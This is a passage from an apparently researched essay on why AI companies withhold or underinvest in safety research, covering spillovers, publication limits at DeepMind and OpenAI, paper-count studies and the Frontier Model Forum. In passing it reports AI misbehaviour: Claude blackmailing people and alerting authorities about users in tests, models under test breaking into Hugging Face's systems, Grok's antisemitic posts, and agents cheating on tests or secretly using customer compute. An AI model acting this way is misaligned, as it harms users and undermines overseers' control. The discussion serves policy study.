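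Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Whether the race to the top makes the world safer therefore depends, as in the publication test, on whether the risk removed outweighs the preparation time lost. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. Zarkesh finds the company's overall effect hard to justify, because it has advanced the frontier itself, helped Chinese developers through distillation and put more pressure on OpenAI and Google.

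### Zarkesh's objection

In the letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's attitude to its rivals undermines its influence over them. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic wants to stay ahead because it doesn't trust others to lead. This gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Altman, because the more it trusted them, the harder it would be to justify its own speed.

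The effect on rivals matters most for the race to the top. Zarkesh writes that when a company has alienated the people it wants to influence, "it is difficult to lead them by example" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). Zarkesh, who now considers their own earlier view of Altman "far too cynical", wants the companies to talk more and agree on shared standards.

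Some kinds of influence don't seem to require trust. DeepSeek used Constitutional AI although it had no friendly relationship with Anthropic, which now accuses it of copying Claude. A company that keeps losing candidates because a rival has a better practice has a reason to match that practice, even if it dislikes the rival. So Zarkesh's objection is weak against the claim that published methods spread.

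The reason to publish is much stronger for precautions that could make a company lose its lead. If company A delays a model and rival B doesn't, A loses customers and B's model is released anyway. A will be more willing to delay if it trusts B to do the same, or can check that B is doing so. *Import AI 468*, an issue of a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026), summarises research from MIT and Columbia that identifies trust and transparency as the two ingredients of a successful slowdown among rival AI firms.

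Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, but Zarkesh expects any agreement to leave room for judgement. Pretraining loss, for example, is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because later training and safeguards also matter. Each company would have to believe that the others were trying to follow the spirit of the agreement. OpenAI took a similar risk when it published its perplexity losses with no assurance that competitors would do the same.

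## Why companies withhold safety research

Outsiders can count the papers an AI company publishes, but they can't measure how much safety research it withholds. Most of the evidence is testimony from current and former employees, who each see only part of one company and may want to defend or criticise it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which used such testimony collected in 2025, expresses confidence that leading developers withhold some safety work, but much less confidence about why.

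### Google DeepMind's approval rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing anything. The scientists said the changes were meant to protect DeepMind's competitive edge.

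An embargo can capture much of the commercial value of secrecy. Suppose a method earns developer A $1 million a month for as long as no rival has it. Developer B would need three months to apply the method once A published it, or twelve months to develop it alone. A earns $3 million if it publishes at once, $9 million if it waits six months, and $12 million if it never publishes. Compared with publishing at once, the embargo earns A an extra $6 million, two thirds of the extra $9 million it would earn from permanent secrecy, while B's users wait six more months for a safer model.

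DeepMind's rules applied to AI research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers it delayed. But former researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competitors such as GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Fear of copying doesn't explain this well, since such a paper would embarrass OpenAI, and DeepMind may instead have wanted to avoid retaliation.

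A missing safety report is easier to notice than a missing paper, because model releases are public. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says that report was brief and Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as limited. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Such reports mostly give test results, which are less useful to a competitor than training methods, so embarrassment or lack of time may explain these gaps better than fear that rivals will copy them.

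### Conflicting accounts from OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025, after leaving OpenAI, that many people there worked on safety but most of their work was unpublished. They focused on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, prompt injection and help with biological weapons. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) notes that French-Owen had been there for just over a year, while the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people.

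Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and that the unpublished work was usually about practical risks. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI does much more work on practical risks than on existential ones.

Current and former employees disagree more directly about pressure not to publish. Gao had felt no such pressure over research that drew attention to existential risk, but warned that a typical colleague's experience might differ. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff recalled the team working on the alignment of very powerful systems being mostly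 free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

OpenAI's economists have made similar complaints. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish, and wrote in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. These complaints concern economic rather than safety research, but the same reluctance may extend to negative findings about how the company's models behave.

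Research can also leave a company through private conversations, which carry more risk for employees since OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three dispute their dismissals (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). One former employee had said in 2025 that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Staff will probably now be more careful about such conversations, even those that would not harm the company.

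### Anthropic and its outside evaluators

The testimony about Anthropic is more favourable but comes from only two unnamed researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. The other said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Neither account shows how Anthropic, now much larger, would treat a result that could lose it a lot of business.

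In 2026 a dispute arose over what outside evaluators could publish about Anthropic and OpenAI. In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

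The companies' positions may have softened since. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

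Those promises don't settle what counts as a secret. A person with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example. An evaluator could therefore be free to reach its own conclusions but unable to publish the evidence for them.

### Reasons for secrecy

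*On closed-door AI safety research* lists many possible reasons for withholding research. Its author suspects that ordinary ones, such as lack of time, explain most unpublished work. The table sorts the main reasons by whether they fit the appropriability argument, in which a company keeps knowledge secret so that rivals can't share the gains.

| Kind of reason | What a company might withhold | Does the argument fit? |
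|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A method that makes its product safer than competitors' products | Yes |
| Commercial | A safeguard that future laws may require | Yes |
| Reputational | Evidence that its model behaves badly | No |
| Reputational | A safeguard that it considers too expensive to use | No |
| Practical | Small improvements that take a long time to write up | Partly |
| Protective | A working attack on a released model | No |
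| Protective | A safety result that also improves capabilities | Partly |

A company that sells to businesses can use safety as a selling point only while competitors can't match it. If such a company finds a reliable way to stop coding agents from cheating on tests, it has a good reason to keep the method secret. Makers of autonomous vehicles guard their crash data for similar reasons. A company that already has a safeguard when the law starts to require it can also win customers from competitors still developing one.

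A company could also delay a paper until the public cares more about AI safety, so that the announcement does more for its reputation. This is risky, because a competitor might publish the same result first or the research might go out of date. According to the essay, companies may do better by building a reputation early, but important research would still attract more attention later.

Companies have the strongest commercial motive to withhold safety methods that solve problems their customers already have. One reader argued that a company has little commercial reason to hide a method that prevents only catastrophes, since customers get the same protection whichever supplier they use. Even an altruistic customer would have as much reason to reward a company for publishing the method as for inventing it, since both make the world safer. The author replied that everyday failures and warnings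 of catastrophe are often hard to separate, and the reader agreed about one example: a model that secretly uses a customer's computing power for its own tasks wastes money and may also be showing early signs of something much more dangerous.

#### Bad headlines

Companies may also withhold a finding because it makes them look bad. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in some tests and, in others, had tried to alert the authorities or the media to serious wrongdoing by its users. One critic of the coverage complained that many news articles vilified Claude, which punished Anthropic for publishing research that others kept private.

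Anthropic's report on the model had called behaviour such as contacting the authorities one of its "concerning extremes", but another reader thought Anthropic had presented it as a desirable feature. The reader compared Claude to a car designed to break down at an expired parking meter so that its owner gets a ticket. Someone else suggested Anthropic could have avoided the problem by testing several companies' models. Anthropic later did so with Petri, which made it easier to see that other developers' models had similar faults.

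A bad headline hurts A even if no rival learns anything useful, so the appropriability argument doesn't explain this kind of secrecy. In the earlier example without a capability gain, a unit of research earned A 1.02 if it published and 0.88 if it didn't. If bad headlines reduce A's return by 0.2 per unit, publishing earns only 0.82 and A keeps the research private. Suppose instead that safer rivals do A no harm, so r is zero. Publishing then earns 1.5 and withholding earns 1, but A still withholds if headlines reduce its return by 0.6. Better protection against copying wouldn't change that decision, because A is withholding the research to avoid bad headlines.

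Car companies have hidden flaws too. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags while someone was driving, but it kept quiet about the defect, which competitors had little reason to copy. It eventually recalled about 2.5 million vehicles, paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, including 124 for deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government. An AI company may find it easier to hide a flaw, because harm from a model can be harder to trace.

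A company may also withhold a safeguard to avoid embarrassment. If it discovers one but decides that it costs too much to run, publishing it would invite people to ask why the company's own models don't have it. The company earns nothing from the unused safeguard, but a competitor with cheaper computing might have used it.

#### Time and effort

Writing a good paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. Companies may also set a high standard for papers that carry their name, and researchers may not think a series of small engineering improvements deserves a paper. Gao guessed that OpenAI valued putting practical safety work into its products much more than writing papers about it.

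Appropriability is still part of this problem. Suppose a paper would cost company A $50,000 in staff time and save each of three competitors $100,000. If A gains less than $50,000 from the paper, perhaps in reputation, it won't write the paper, even though it doesn't mind competitors using the work. A company in this position needs help with the writing or a quicker way to publish. One suggestion is to publish early results as short research notes.

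#### Preventing harm

Some secrecy protects the public. A company that finds a way around the safeguards of a released model shouldn't publish instructions while the attack still works. It may also want to check an alarming early result before publishing it, so that a false alarm doesn't make people ignore a real one later.

Another concern is that models learn from published research. A model trained on many claims that AI systems deceive people might become more likely to deceive people itself, an effect that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner suggests filtering such material out of the training data. He doesn't want pessimists about AI to stop sharing their views, and doubts that their silence would make much difference, since models train on trillions of other tokens.

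A company worried only about misuse could tell other developers about an attack privately, so that they could protect their own models. If it refused, it would probably have another motive as well. A refusal is weaker evidence of another motive when the safety research also improves capabilities. Sharing that research with even a few competitors could speed up the AI race, so the company might refuse for either public-spirited or selfish reasons.

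### The costs to everyone else

Withholding safety research most directly harms people who use, or are affected by, a competitor's less safe model. The first company to build very powerful AI might also be one that never learned of a safeguard its competitors had. If all the companies had shared their safety methods, it would matter less which of them got there first.

Secrecy also wastes money. If four developers each spend $10 million solving the same problem, they spend $40 million in total. If one published its solution and the other three each spent $1 million adapting it, the total would be $13 million. Repeating the work can reveal mistakes in the original result, but not if all four companies keep their results secret, because nobody can compare them.

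Independent researchers have to guess what companies are doing. A university team might spend a year on a problem that company A solved long ago, or avoid an obvious problem because it assumes A is working on it when nobody is. The essay notes that repeating A's work has some value, since a public version of the result would be available to every developer.

### Whether secrecy builds safety teams

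The essay also describes a possible benefit. If safety-conscious companies publish less, competitors can't rely on their work and may have to build their own safety teams. Those teams would understand their methods more deeply and might apply them better. They would also use money and staff that might otherwise have gone into capabilities.

The four-developer model partly supports this. Suppose that publishing raises β from 0.2 to 0.8 and brings the developers no other benefit. With v at 1 and r at 0.6, each developer does 0.88 units of research when all four withhold, compared with 0.52 when all four publish. But each developer's safety is lower when all four withhold, at 1.41 compared with 1.77, because the extra research doesn't make up for what it no longer learns from the others.

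Secrecy can even shrink safety teams if companies need to do their own research to use other people's, because employing people who understand published work is less worthwhile when there is less of it. In the version of the model that includes this need for "absorptive capacity", each developer does 1.14 units of research when all four withhold and 1.92 when they publish. The hoped-for growth in safety teams also depends on pressure from customers or regulators, since a company that faces none can go without a safety team.

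An obvious failure could create such pressure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. The essay suggests that the incident may have helped the case for regulation. It couldn't have had that effect if xAI had used other companies' safety research to prevent it. This argument for withholding research works only for failures that do little lasting damage, and a company that withholds a safeguard can't know in advance how serious its competitors' failures will be.

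## How much safety research companies do

The four-developer model predicts that companies will do less safety research than would be best for society, partly because of spillovers. Testing this would require data on how much safety research companies do, an estimate of the best amount, and a way to separate the effect of spillovers from other causes. So far, researchers have mostly counted published papers, and journalists have reported some information on computing power and staff.

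### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Its purpose was to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding work that companies would do anyway. To be counted, a paper had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It also had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation.

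The researchers looked through the websites by hand, searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in their titles, and assigned each paper to the best-fitting topic. An early version missed some papers because of faulty code, and the corrected version includes 80. The researchers also considered whether each topic could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They did not consider the values of leaders and staff, because they could not tell how these would affect the choice of topics.

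| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Makes models much more useful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses potential recruits and may help explain decisions to regulators |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking (AI that gathers money or influence) | 3 | Preventing it could make agents less useful |
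| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current AI methods) | 2 | Pays off late, if at all |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Could bring bad publicity |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
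| Control (limiting what a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little publicity value, but could make more models usable |

Fifty of the 80 papers were about human feedback or interpretability. Human feedback has an obvious commercial use, while interpretability has a weaker one. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason.

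Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to find much more attractive later:

- Research on model organisms could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also help a court find a company negligent, by showing that the company knew what could go wrong.
- When several companies' AI systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whose system was at fault, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
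- Safety by design could take many years, and the first systems it produced might be less capable than ordinary ones.

These explanations would hold even if rivals could copy nothing. In the four-developer model, they imply a low v (what a developer earns from a unit of its own safety) rather than a high spillover rate. The study therefore supports the view that companies favour profitable safety work, but provides little evidence that spillovers to rivals discourage them from doing safety research.

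Readers criticised the study in comments on a post about it (Stein-Perlman 2024, in *IAPS*). One asked why control was not among the neglected topics, since no company had published a paper on it and the incentives seemed weak. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take it up if outsiders could show that it worked. The same reader pointed out that research on model organisms could weaken the case for regulation if it showed that making a model misbehave is hard.

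Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. Conmy listed three missing papers that would have raised the interpretability total by about a sixth, along with some borderline ones. One of the study's authors replied that neither search had found them, and that adding them by hand would have treated the companies inconsistently. Conmy also named two DeepMind blog posts that seemed as good as some short Anthropic updates included in the study. Those updates were counted because Anthropic's website called them papers, so a company could raise its total by calling more of its work papers.

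### Little research on products in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they included policy research and studies of AI products already in use.

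Joint papers were credited in proportion to each institution's share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. This is surprising if leakage is the main obstacle, because a university loses no customers when others use its research.

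Counting published papers can overstate the share of a company's research that is about safety, because companies tend to keep capabilities research secret. Suppose developer A completes 10 safety projects and 90 other projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 42 of the others. Safety then makes up 16% of its published projects but 10% of all its projects.

Companies' safety papers were mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to examine company and university papers on testing, and only about 15–35% dealt substantially with systems in use. Just four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, although companies widely use both as safeguards.

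Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight areas of risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Papers in these areas made up 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Many of these papers were not about safety. For example, only 26% of the medical ones were.

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, but about a third as much on misinformation. This fits the idea that companies concentrate on failures their customers notice. But they also wrote less than half as much on medicine, even though hospitals would presumably pay for safer products. These comparisons rest on few papers, with about 24 from companies on accuracy and 8 on misinformation.

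According to Strauss and colleagues, companies avoid publishing research on their products' effects partly because it could put off customers or help people sue. Universities can't easily do this research instead, because companies keep the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention away from the effects of current products and towards what a future model might do. If they are right about that, profit doesn't fully explain the lack of research.

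The research that companies do publish is widely cited. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. OpenAI's true count is probably higher, because the collection seems to have left out its InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Citations are only a rough sign that other people use a result, but they suggest that companies' published safety research spills over widely.

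*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) examines how the share of safety research at three AI companies changed over time. Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and had a Google model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

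A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had probably missed. Anthropic may also have started writing more about its products without doing less safety research. DeepMind's share is hard to compare with the others' because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. Finke had assumed that successful results would appear after about six months, but another reader replied that companies rarely publish anything that helps improve their best models.

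### Computing power and staff

Computing power could be a better measure than papers, since a company uses it whether or not it publishes the results. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. It promised the team 20% of its computing power (Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, July 2023).

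OpenAI's promise specified 20%, but outsiders could not see how the company divided up its chips. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

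The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI pledged 20% of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If that computing power was 100 units, the team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the growing company used 250 units in the first year, the team's share would be 2%. A share of 1–2% would therefore not prove on its own that OpenAI broke its promise. The rejected requests and the early end of the team are stronger evidence.

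A more recent figure of 20% measures computing used to run a safeguard rather than to do research. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing used by the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the system covered a quarter of the company's computing, it would add 5% to the total. A rival could copy the monitor's design, but running the monitor at OpenAI doesn't protect the rival's own systems, so spillovers give OpenAI no reason to spend less on running it.

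OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It acted after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI thus accepted considerable costs for safety, but only once it faced a serious problem of its own.

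A company's number of safety staff depends on whom it counts. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July 2026 and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). After a merger like this, someone who spends half the week on safety could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none. The more than 100 people Anthropic reportedly moved to safety work in late 2026 may have included engineers who apply known safeguards as well as researchers who develop new ones.

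A company's safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs used only a small part of the research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). For example, a company might use 50 units of computing to serve customers, 45 for experiments and 5 to train its final model. If 4.5 of the units for experiments went to safety, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4.5% of all its computing, 9% of its research computing (experiments and final training) or 10% of its computing for experiments.

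### The search for direct evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 acknowledged that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking" and relied instead on economic theory and evidence from other industries. For example, some early commercial airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin profit margins, cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive.

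The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no figures for safety investment in its discussion of market failures. It again argues that companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that reduces harm, because much of the harm falls on other people. This problem is separate from spillovers. Elsewhere, the report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

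*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes direct evidence on competitive pressure as limited, and tests how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to take more risks. This supports the idea that racing makes developers less careful, but provides little evidence on whether they avoid research that rivals could copy.

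Expert opinion is another indirect source of evidence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority, and treats this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. When the survey's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, the combined share stayed the same but fewer experts chose "much more". The survey suggests that most experts see a shortfall, but it does not measure the shortfall or identify its cause. Experts could have given the same answers if companies neglected safety only because they didn't have to pay for the harm their models do.

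### Why a low share doesn't prove a shortfall

A company can increase its spending on safety research while devoting a smaller share of its research budget to it. If a company spends $50 million of a $500 million research budget on safety one year and $100 million of a $2 billion budget the next, its safety spending doubles but the share falls from 10% to 5%.

Safety research may also need less money than capabilities research. If a small team can find a flaw in a model for $1 million, while a new model costs $1 billion to develop, splitting the budget equally would make little sense. Whether A does enough safety research depends on how much good one more dollar of it would do. If an extra $1 million would be worth $5 million to society, A is doing too little, even if safety takes up half of its budget. If it would be worth only $500,000, A is doing enough, even if the share is 2%.

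Some companies can do less safety research because they can use the work of others. Epoch AI argues that developers behind the frontier should be able to learn what works from the leaders and skip many expensive experiments. The same could apply to safety methods that the leaders publish, so a follower that spends little on safety research might still have a fairly safe model. Universities and nonprofits also do safety research. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought safety research from outside the leading companies was competitive with theirs, and that counting papers was a poor way to compare them.

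A high share also does not prove that a company does enough. In the four-developer model, the best amount of research at β = 0.5 is about seven times what each developer chooses, however little they spend on capabilities. A company could also raise its reported share by counting commercially useful work as safety research. Excluding papers on human feedback reduces the total that Delaney and colleagues found from 80 to 49, or about one paper every two months from each company. That would exclude too much, because some of these papers were about ways to supervise AI systems that know more than people.

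Secrecy makes all these counts less reliable. Delaney and colleagues warned that robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, because a paper describing a company's defences could help attackers get around them. They also expected companies to hold back some honesty research, because it could make their products more useful. Companies may therefore publish few papers on a topic because they neglect it or because they consider the work too valuable to share. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many hours and how much computing power each company devotes to the topic.

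### How to isolate the effect of spillovers

Even if companies were shown to do too little safety research, the cause could be something other than spillovers, such as racing or harm to others that companies don't have to pay for. One way to separate these causes would be to compare safety topics that differ in how easily a company can keep the results to itself. Rivals can easily copy a general training method from a paper, but not a probe that works only on company A's model. If spillovers discourage research, company A would be expected to do less work on easily copied topics than on otherwise similar ones.

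In practice the topics usually differ in other ways too. The table uses hypothetical values to show how much research the four-developer model predicts for four kinds of topic. For failures that customers notice, v is 1 and r (what a developer loses when its rivals become safer) is 0.6. For catastrophic risks, v is 0.2 and r is zero, because customers don't choose a supplier based on those risks.

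| | Hard to copy (β = 0.2) | Easy to copy (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that customers notice | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Catastrophic risks | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Someone who compared a hard-to-copy method for preventing everyday failures with an easy-to-copy method for preventing catastrophes would find a difference of 0.68 and might attribute all of it to leakage. In the model, leakage reduces research on everyday failures by only 0.36 and does not affect research on catastrophes. A fair test would compare hard-to-copy and easy-to-copy methods for preventing the same kind of failure, and check whether the difference is larger for everyday failures, as the model predicts.

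The existing studies can't show whether companies do less safety research when rivals can easily copy it. Delaney and colleagues grouped papers by scientific topic, and a topic such as robustness includes both general methods and defences designed for a single product. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, but the two differ in funding, data and reasons for publishing as well as in what they lose when others copy their work. Both studies also counted papers, and companies may publish less of their easily copied research even if they do just as much of it.

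Another approach would be to look for a change that made copying easier or harder without affecting how much safety is worth. Economists have similarly used changes in tax credits to measure spillovers in other industries. A possible example for AI is California's 2024 rule against enforcing non-compete clauses signed in other states. If easier movement of staff discourages safety research, companies in California should have cut back on it relative to those elsewhere. But the rule also made it easier for those companies to hire experts from competitors, and it took effect during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

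There are also very few frontier developers, so a change of strategy at one of them could outweigh the effect of any law. Comparing many topics within each company would partly solve this problem, because all the topics would share the company's overall strategy and budget. Researchers would need confidential records of the time and computing power used on each topic, and would have to judge how easy the results were to copy without knowing how much of either the company had used.

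## Sharing and joint research among rivals

Companies that lose part of the benefit of their research to rivals can agree to fund it together, which gives the group a reason to consider every member's gains. How well this works depends on whether the members agree on how much research to do or only on sharing the results.

### Joint budgets and free-riders

If the developers in the four-developer model agree to share everything, β rises from 0.5 to 1. If they still set their own budgets, each cuts its research from 0.7 units to 0.4, and its model's safety falls from 1.75 to 1.6. If they also set their budgets jointly to maximise their total profit, each does 1.6 units of research and safety rises to 6.4. Joint budgets raise research here because β is above the threshold of 1/3. Each developer then earns 1.28 from safety after paying for its research, up from 0.46 before the agreement.

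Free-riding threatens this arrangement. If developer A secretly does 0.4 units of research instead of 1.6, every developer's safety falls equally, to 5.2, so A loses no customers. Its research costs fall from 1.28 to 0.08, which raises its profit to 2.00, while each of the others earns 0.80. The others have the same incentive, and if all four act on it, they are back at 0.4 units each.

Members of a joint research project can make cheating harder by paying into a common laboratory in advance, because money is easier to check than effort. Even then, a member could send its weaker researchers to the laboratory and keep its most promising idea to itself.

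An agreement must also deal with companies that don't join. Suppose A, B and C share everything and set their budgets jointly, while D stays outside. If half of the group's research leaks to D and half of D's leaks to the group, each member does 1.5 units and D's safety is 2.95. If nothing leaks, each member does 1.8 units but D's safety is only 1.0. Keeping results inside the group gives members more reason to pay for research but leaves D's users less safe.

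### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and each of the six companies has an employee on the board. Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. That can pay for meetings and technical reports but not a large laboratory.

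The Forum comes closest to joint research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme supported by its four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. The companies that paid for the test probably lose little business by sharing it, but because safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, each company has a reason to leave such funding to others.

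In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it covers

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and the effects of poisoned training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

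General training methods such as Constitutional AI don't obviously belong in any of these categories, and neither do everyday failures such as wrong refusals. A member can report a jailbreak without revealing how it trains its models. The agreement therefore covers information that companies lose relatively little by sharing and leaves out much of the knowledge they have the strongest commercial reasons to protect.

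Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists permitted uses, such as testing models, detecting misuse and generating training data to fix a known safety gap. These limits should reduce capability spillovers, although one company can't easily see what another's engineers do with a report.

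By February 2026, members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't measure them. Its public descriptions of the agreement include no minimum contribution, audits or penalties, so the agreement seems to depend on members' goodwill and their fear that others will stop sharing with a company that only takes. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear legal trouble or competitive harm.

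The Forum's membership is also limited. It does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Smaller companies, which have fewer people to look for attacks, would have to wait longer.

### Testing each other's models

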